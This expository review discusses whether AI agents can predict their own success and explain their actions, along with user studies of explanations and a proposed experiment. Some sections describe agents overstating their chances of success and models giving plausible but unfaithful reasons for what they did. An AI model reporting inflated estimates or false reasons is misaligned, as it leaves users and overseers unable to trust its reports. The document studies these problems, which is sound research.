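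### Asking an agent whether it will succeed

An agent that runs on a language model can answer questions about itself in the user's language. Researchers can test one kind of answer by asking the agent how likely it is to complete a task and then letting it try. The agent's overconfidence is its average predicted chance of success minus its actual success rate.

*Blind Spots* (2026) did this with tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each model saw only the task description before it gave its estimate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also asked agents after they had finished, when they should have known more:

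| Model | When it gave the estimate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | before starting | 13 points on easier tasks, 15 on harder ones |
| Tmax-9B | before starting | 22 and 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | before starting | 38 and 41 points |
| Gemini | after finishing | 55 points (predicted 77%, achieved 22%) |

The tasks differ, so the Gemini figure isn't directly comparable with the others. But all the models in *Blind Spots* were overconfident on both sets of tasks, and the small ones were the most overconfident. Their estimates were lower for the harder tasks, but fell by less than their success rates did.

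Someone who relied on Gemini's estimates would expect 23 failures in 100 tasks and get 78. Suppose each success earns £1 and each failure costs £1. By its own estimates, Gemini would gain an average of 54p per task, so it would accept the work, but it would actually lose 56p per task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found this pattern in the language models it tested. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high.

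Overconfidence would be easy to correct if every estimate were too high by the same amount, but a user also needs the estimates to be higher on tasks the agent will complete than on tasks it will fail. Suppose two agents each complete five tasks out of ten. One predicts 80% for every task. The other predicts 95% for the five it will complete and 65% for the five it will fail. Both are overconfident by 30 points on average, but a user can learn to trust the second agent's higher estimates. The first agent's estimates don't help because they are the same for every task. The café robot that always picks up cans but never plates could predict 70% for everything and not be overconfident on average, but its estimates wouldn't help a user tell which tasks it will fail.

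Barkan and colleagues found that most models could tell the two kinds of task apart better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. After seeing their own failures, some models lowered their estimates and made much better decisions, but others didn't.

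Training an agent on its own results can also help it predict its failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small agents in text-based worlds for stating a level of confidence that matched the outcome. The agents got better at telling which tasks they would fail, with no drop in the number they completed. They didn't clearly get better at telling which attempts at the same task would fail. Such estimates could help a user decide which tasks to hand over, but the user would still have to check the results.

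The wording of the question also matters. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, estimates made after the work tended to be most accurate when the reviewing agent had to look for bugs instead of judging whether the work was correct. Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. People might get better answers from an agent by asking "What is wrong with this?" than "Did it work?", though the household-robot study suggests few would think to do so.

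Even an accurate estimate describes only part of a safe limit, because it gives neither the conditions for failure nor the side effects.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An agent can also explain why it acted. Its explanation is faithful if it matches what the system does and what drives its choices, so a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. Suppose a household robot takes the long way to the kitchen and says the short way is blocked. If it keeps taking the long way after someone clears the short way, but switches once a rug is removed, then the rug was the real reason and the robot's explanation was unfaithful.

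*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes two standards for robots that write out their reasoning before they move. Behavioural faithfulness can be judged by comparing the text with the actions. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the text to help cause the action, so checking it means changing the text to see whether the action changes.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) swapped the name of one object for another in a robot's instructions or in its written reasoning, across 40 simulated tasks. Wrong reasoning made the robot act wrongly. When the instruction was wrong, inserting the reasoning that the robot had written for the correct instruction repaired its behaviour. This robot's written reasoning therefore does affect its movements. Performance fell mostly in tasks where only the language specified the goal, so the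 reasoning may matter much less when the robot can tell from the camera image what to do.

Other results are less reassuring. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene and writes down its reasoning. A classifier sorted the stated reasons into five types. The assigned type matched the correct one in 37.8% of cases before further training, 42.5% after training for accurate decisions, and 47.4% after training that also aimed at faithfulness.

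The paper warns against reading this rise as a gain in faithfulness. A model could make a decision for one reason and then write down a different, correct one. It could also act on a bad reason and report it accurately, which would count as a mismatch here. When the researchers looked for the reason in the model's internal activity, they found signs that the model constructs it while writing rather than reporting one that already existed.

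Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, measures faithfulness by comparing how much each part of the input affects the model's decision with how much it affects the explanation. The two should match. In tests across several families of models, how well they matched was only weakly related to how often the decisions were correct, so good performance on a task does not show that a model's explanations are faithful. Training improved the match without making the decisions worse.

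### What a shared language leaves open

Language models have removed much of the work of closing the vocabulary gap, but they have not closed it completely. A user can ask an agent whether it can wash wool without first defining "wool" as a predicate or training a classifier to recognise it, and the agent will answer in ordinary English.

But how easy it is to ask a system a question has little to do with whether its answer is true. The language model that wrongly described a search robot as a rescue robot used words that everyone understands. When the older methods lacked a concept, they could fail to produce an explanation, which would alert the user to the problem. A language model can nearly always produce a sentence, so the user may get no sign that a concept is missing.

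Fluency also doesn't help a user who asks about the wrong situation. A language-model agent with the same hidden limit as the invented Zelda policy could truthfully say that it can defeat Ganon. It could reliably add "but not while I'm carrying the key" only if it had failed that way before, or if somebody had tested it and given it the results. A capability model learned from such tests could supply the missing condition for the language model to put into words, and could help check what the agent says.

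## What users can predict after an explanation

An explanation makes a system safer to use only if it changes what people expect from the system. For that purpose, understanding a system means being able to predict correctly what it will do and where it will fail.

A single accuracy score can hide poor understanding. Suppose a household robot completes 95 jobs out of 100. An owner who expects it to complete every job is right 95% of the time but predicts none of the failures. An owner who expects it to fail at every job predicts all five failures but none of the successes. A good test therefore reports both the share of failures and the share of successes that people predict.

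People can like an explanation, feel that they understand it, or trust the system more without getting better at predicting what it will do. When Mansi and colleagues asked a doctor what actions the information in an AI system would lead to, the doctor replied, "I think I would trust the application more," which is a good result only if the application deserves more trust.

Being able to control a system is also different from being able to predict it. In the pole-balancing game that Boulard and colleagues studied, most pairs learned to steer the cart, but that doesn't mean they could have predicted when the controller would drop the pole. Of the 22 players who knew from the start that an AI controlled the cart, 15 said they forgot this while playing.

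### Planning with capabilities or with keys

Verma and colleagues tested whether people find it easier to reason about the Zelda player's capabilities than about its keys. They recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and split them into two groups of 54. After everyone read the rules of the game, one group read descriptions of the five keys and the other read descriptions of the six capabilities the assessor had discovered. Participants chose a short phrase to sum up each description, and the rest of the survey used those phrases.

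For each of the next five questions, participants saw two pictures of the game and picked one of five options for how Link could get from one situation to the other. The capability group answered faster on all five questions, with p-values below 0.05, and gave more correct answers. The researchers report significance tests for response times but not for accuracy.

The reported exclusions are off by one. The researchers say they discarded 23 of the 108 people for wrongly answering a sixth question that contained its own answer. But the analysis covers 41 people in the key group and 43 in the capability group, which leaves 24 missing. A difference of one person would hardly change the result.

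The answer options matter more because they differed between the groups. In the sample question, people in the key group had to compare strings of 13 or more keystrokes and keep track of which way Link was facing. People in the capability group compared sequences of capabilities, each of which can stand for several keystrokes, so some of the time they saved was probably reading time. The study shows that capabilities are a more convenient way to describe a route, but the faster group didn't necessarily know more about the system.

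The short phrases alone may also account for much of the effect. Someone who knows the rules and sees "Defeat Ganon" and "Pick Key" can plan a route without remembering any preconditions or effects. A third group with only the phrases would have shown how much the full descriptions added.

The study also didn't ask participants which tasks would fail. Participants chose a way to reach a situation shown on the screen. The sample question included "None of the above", but this meant only that none of the listed sequences worked. The questions were about what Link *can* do under the rules, so the correct answers would be the same for any competent player. Someone could get all five right without knowing about a weakness in a particular policy, such as being unable to defeat Ganon while carrying the key.

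The phrases participants chose give some evidence of how readable the descriptions were. All 43 people in the capability group chose the right phrase for four of the six capabilities. For going next to the door, 91% were right, and the rest thought Link was going next to a wall. For picking up the key, 84% were right, and the other seven or so people thought Link was breaking it. Perhaps they noticed only that the key left its cell, which happens either way. Participants chose from a list of eight phrases, so naming the capabilities unaided would have been harder.

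### Learning a hidden rule

Sreedharan and colleagues tested their answers to "why not do this instead?" on 100 graduate students, none of whom had supplied the concepts. Forty of them chose the more useful of two explanations. When the alternative failed, 19 of 20 preferred an explanation that named the missing concept to one that gave only the failed action and the state it failed in. When the alternative cost too much, 16 of 20 preferred a concept-based explanation to a list of each step's cost. If people had chosen at random, 16 or more of 20 would have picked the concept-based explanation less than 1% of the time.

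Even so, participants didn't find the explanations especially complete. On average, they rated completeness 3.47 out of 5 when the explanation covered a failed alternative and 3.21 when it covered a less efficient one.

The other 60 students played the version of Sokoban in which pushing the box with the switch off ends the game. They had three minutes to finish, and the researchers offered bonuses for the fastest times. Whenever players broke the hidden rule, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group got the concept-based explanation in words, and the other got a saliency map, which highlighted the switch among other parts of the picture.

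The researchers discarded 12 responses from people who hadn't confirmed that they looked at the explanation. That left these results:

| Explanation | People | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based, in words | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The gap in time was much larger than the gap in steps because the saliency-map group took about 2.6 seconds per step, compared with about 1.2 for the other group. The saliency-map group probably spent much of the extra time working out what to do and what the picture meant.

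The explanation in words stated the rule players needed, so it is not surprising that they finished sooner. But they learned a fact about the puzzle and didn't have to predict how an AI system would play it. The study also had no group without an explanation, so the saliency maps may have helped a little, done nothing or slowed people down. Graduate students may also be better than most people at using a tersely stated rule.

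### Predicting what a learned policy will do

Several studies have tested understanding more directly, with learned policies. In an early one, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people watch an AI system play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bar charts of the rewards the system expected, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood how the system worked significantly better than the group that saw neither.

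Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They trained agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* with four different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people then saw the explanations and picked one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation.

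| What the explanation showed | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 68% | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in a sentence | 28.7% | 55% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 3.23 |

People clearly did better than guessing on all four goals only when they saw the video. With the forecast of rewards, they did well on one goal, losing a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People seem to have assumed that certain parts of the screen mattered for each goal, but the network relied on different parts.

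People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to which explanation worked. They thought they understood the one-sentence explanation almost as well as the video, but their answers after reading the sentence were right little more often than guesses. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. A clear sentence about the next action evidently feels informative even when it gives little information about the goal.

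Zhang and colleagues found that explanations improved prediction in a study of simulated rescue robots. In it, 29 university students guessed a robot's next move, read an explanation and guessed again. The odds of a correct guess were about four times as high with explanations based on a decision path as with no explanation. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 80% of the time.

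The odds were also about 14 times as high as with explanations based on a sample of the robot's past moves. If the two comparisons can be combined, those explanations made people worse at predicting than no explanation at all. That is plausible, since they tended to describe every robot as a rescuer. Preferences again didn't match the prediction results. Participants preferred explanations by a human expert to those based on decision paths, but the two didn't differ significantly in how well they helped people predict.

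Users can prefer the explanations that help them predict more accurately. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), each participant used both a new kind of explanation and an existing one to predict whether a team of agents would do certain tasks. Participants answered more questions correctly with the new kind and rated it higher. The researchers think it helped because it showed which conditions for a task were certain and which were uncertain.

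Even two subjective measures can disagree. Winikoff found a significant preference between contrastive and full explanations in four of six scenarios, but no significant difference in how people rated the quality of the two types in any scenario.

An explanation can also be accurate without helping people work with a system. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played a cooking game with an AI partner over four sessions. The partner either announced what it was doing, such as picking up an onion, in text or speech, or gave no explanation. The explanations had no significant effect on the team's performance, and people who heard them spoken felt less of a bond with the partner.

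A null result from 38 people can't rule out a modest benefit, and the study measured performance, not prediction. But the announcements may have failed to help because the partner chose its subtask afresh at every step, without planning ahead. An announcement was true when the partner made it but didn't commit the partner to anything, so a teammate who relied on it could be wrong a moment later.

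The effect of an explanation also depends on who receives it. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier *Minecraft* experiment by Paleja and others, in which short status reports improved novices' performance but explanations made experts perform worse. People also differ in how they reason about a policy. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* analysed 363 explanations that participants wrote while learning how a robot behaves. Many mentioned features of the environment, how much these penalised the robot and how the robot traded them off. The thesis links this way of reasoning to better predictions, but notes that people who predict well may simply be more inclined to reason this way.

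### From a few answers to a general belief

Most people never read a formal explanation of a language model. They ask it a few things, see how it does and decide what else to use it for. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form general beliefs about a model from a few answers. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

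For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. An answer about a television sitcom, for example, has little effect on whether people expect the model to do arithmetic. Mistakes had more influence than successes. A program trained on the judgments predicted an average 46% chance that someone would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one.

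When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly, which made people more confident that it could solve an arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

A more capable model can give worse results if users overestimate what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first model is limited will give it only arithmetic, and all its answers will be right. A user who decides that the second is good at mathematics may give it ten questions in each of the three subjects, and a third of its answers will be wrong.

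Vafa and colleagues measured this problem with a score that depends on how much a mistake matters. For each question, let *y* be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *b* be the user's belief that it will be right, from 0 to 1. The score is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

A larger *α* puts more weight on wrong answers. Each value of *α* corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. On scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.569 at the 50% threshold, the best of eight models. At the 99% threshold it scored 0.379, the worst of the eight, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored 0.392.

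The difference at 99% is small, and the beliefs in this calculation came from the program trained to imitate people, not directly from people. The models are old, so the ranking is weak evidence about those of late 2026. The study covered only what people infer from a single answer, and they may do better after weeks of use. The underlying mistake is probably more durable, because it comes from how people judge one another. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes related work by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), who found that people expect tasks that are hard for a person to be hard for a language model too.

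That expectation fails whenever a system's abilities are uneven in ways that a person's are not. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that small changes in wording or formatting can turn success into failure, and that a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use well if people can't tell where it is reliable. The MiniGrid agent that could fetch a key from across the grid but not from close by was uneven in the same way.

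Letting users ask questions can therefore do more than leave gaps in their knowledge, because a few good answers can make them more confident about the tasks they didn't ask about. A capability description might correct this. Vafa and colleagues suggest testing whether tools that show people where a model performs well would improve their generalisations.

### Asking compared with reading

None of these studies tests the central argument for capability discovery, which is that non-experts who ask their own questions miss a system's limits and that an unrequested description would reveal them. A direct test would have people sort tasks into safe and unsafe after asking questions, after reading a capability description, or after both. A fourth group that does neither would show how much people can guess:

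| | No description | Capability description |
|---|---|---|
| **No questions** | Introduction only | Introduction, then description |
| **Free questions** | Introduction, then questions | Introduction, description, then questions |

The system could be a simulated household robot. Before the experiment, the researchers would decide which results are unacceptable and how often the robot must succeed. They would then test it repeatedly on every task in the experiment to determine which tasks are safe by those standards. An automated assessor would produce the description, and the researchers would leave its mistakes in, because no existing product provides perfect descriptions written by an expert.

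All four groups would sort the same 40 tasks, half of them unsafe, and choose from the same two answers, which avoids the problem of different options in the 2022 study. Many of the tasks should come in pairs that differ in only one condition, such as fetching tea with a full battery and with a nearly empty one. The tasks should use pictures or everyday words that don't repeat the description's wording, so that people who had read it couldn't succeed by matching phrases.

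The questioners need true answers, or the experiment would measure the robot's accuracy as well as people's ability to ask questions. A researcher or a program could answer from the test records and say when the records don't cover a question. Fouilhé and colleagues show how to run this kind of study online. Their 131 participants watched a short video, had up to ten minutes to practise questioning a planner, and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for a good result. But the researchers kept only people who had used the explanation interface at least once. Using that rule in this experiment would exclude people who hesitate to ask.

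Participants also shouldn't see the robot fail beforehand, because seeing a failure prompts people to ask about it, and the claim is about limits that users have had no reason to suspect. *xSRL* (2024) showed participants a video of an agent failing under attack, then compared how accurately they answered questions about safe and unsafe agents with different explanations. That design suits a study of how well people follow an explanation, but not a test of this claim.

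The main result would be how many of the 20 unsafe tasks people recognise as unsafe and how many of the 20 safe tasks they accept. Participants could also say how confident they are in each answer. Satisfaction and trust need separate questions, as in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), which treats satisfaction, trust, mental effort and recognising the cause of a failure as separate outcomes.

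If the argument is right, people who read the description will recognise more unsafe tasks than people who only ask questions. If the two groups do equally well, there is little reason to describe capabilities before users ask about them, at least for that robot. If people who do both clearly do best, the description may work partly by giving them something to ask about. Researchers could check the record of their questions to see whether they asked better ones.

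Requiring a fifth group to ask at least ten questions could show whether participants hesitated to ask or didn't know what to ask. If this group does as well as the people who read the description, the main problem was hesitation. Participants who still miss the unsafe tasks didn't know what to ask.

The experiment should include at least one limit that the description can't express, such as the robot scratching the floor when the vocabulary has no word for scratches. People who have read a long and mostly correct description might assume it covers everything, and so be more likely than other participants to call tasks involving that limit safe. The description would then improve their predictions about the limits it names but worsen their predictions about the rest.

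The groups would have to be larger than those in the 2022 study. Suppose that the share of unsafe tasks people recognise varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/10)² ≈ 63 people

That makes 252 people for the four groups, or 315 with the fifth. With 41 and 43 people, the smallest difference the researchers could detect as reliably would be about 12 points.
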